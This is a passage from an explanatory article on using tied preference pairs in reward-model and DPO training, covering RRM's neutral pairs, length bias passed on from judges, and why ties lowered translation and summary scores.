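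*RRM* makes ties without judging quality. It creates "neutral" pairs by combining a prompt with two responses written for other prompts, and trains the reward model towards a win probability of 0.5 on them. For example, a question about taxes might come with a recipe and a sorting function, neither of which answers it. The method also adds pairs in which a response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only the added pairs for which an ordinary reward model's win probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. For neutral pairs, this means at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, so the filter also favours ties with large reward differences.

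The whole method worked well, but the neutral pairs contributed little, and most of the improvement came from the other added pairs. Language models trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% for those trained with the ordinary one. Without the neutral pairs, the rate was still 51.7%. The MT-Bench score was slightly higher without them, at 8.44 against 8.31, and the average response length was almost the same, at 1,722 and 1,723 characters.

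*Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory of tie training doesn't cover neutral pairs. The recipe and the sorting function differ in content as well as length and style, so a tie between them may also weaken features that matter when a response is on topic.

### Judges who share the bias

The effect of training on ties also depends on who decides that two responses are equal. Suppose a judge likes long answers and unknowingly adds 0.4 to the longer one. The judge will call a tie when the longer response is otherwise worse by 0.4. To score these two responses equally, the model must also add 0.4 for length. Training on such ties therefore pulls the model's length weight towards the judge's bias. This reduces the model's length bias if its weight was 0.8, but increases it if the weight was 0.1.

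Ties can therefore correct a model that relies on length more than the judge does, but they can't correct the judge's own reliance on length. A developer could still benefit by using more careful judges for the ties, for example by having quick raters label the decisive pairs and experts check a much smaller set of ties. The hotel results suggest that even a 10% share of ties can help considerably.

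The obvious alternative is to have judges pick the slightly better of two nearly equal responses. This is riskier because a bias towards length has the most influence on close pairs. If the responses are equally good and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule with the same bonus of 0.4, the longer one wins about 60% of the time. Training on these choices teaches the model to prefer length, whereas training on random labels does not.

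A developer could also collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. Such pairs reduce the length weight more directly, but they work only for features the developer can name and measure. Too many could also teach the model to prefer short answers. Randomly labelled ties don't push the length weight below zero, because the loss on them is lowest when the weight is zero.

### Why ties lowered the scores in ordinary DPO

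Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best translation and summary scores. That seems to contradict the hotel results, since both experiments applied the same loss to ties.

One difference is that the translation experiments labelled the translation with the higher BLEURT score as the winner of each tie, so the labels could reinforce any feature that tends to raise BLEURT scores. This probably explains little, because each tie paired the two translations with the closest scores, which made the choice of winner almost arbitrary.

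The choice of test matters more. BLEURT both selected the translation pairs and graded the finished models, so its correlations stayed the same from training to testing. If BLEURT favours a certain phrasing for no good reason, a model that learns the phrasing scores higher in both, and ties that weaken this habit can only lower its test score. One of the experiments on spurious features showed a similar drop. When the test data kept the original correlation, adding all 2,000 ties reduced Llama's accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task but made almost no difference on the hotel task.

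Chen and colleagues also chose their pairs differently, selecting ties for their similar scores without trying to make them differ in irrelevant features. Their summary ties had the smallest reward differences, and *Selective Tie Learning* predicts that such ties have the least effect on spurious features.

Both lines of work agree that ties hold d near zero on equal pairs, which limits how far training can move the model in directions that don't improve quality. This lowered the KL divergence in the translation experiments, where half of the pairs were ties. The effect was weaker for the summaries, where only about one pair in eight was a tie.
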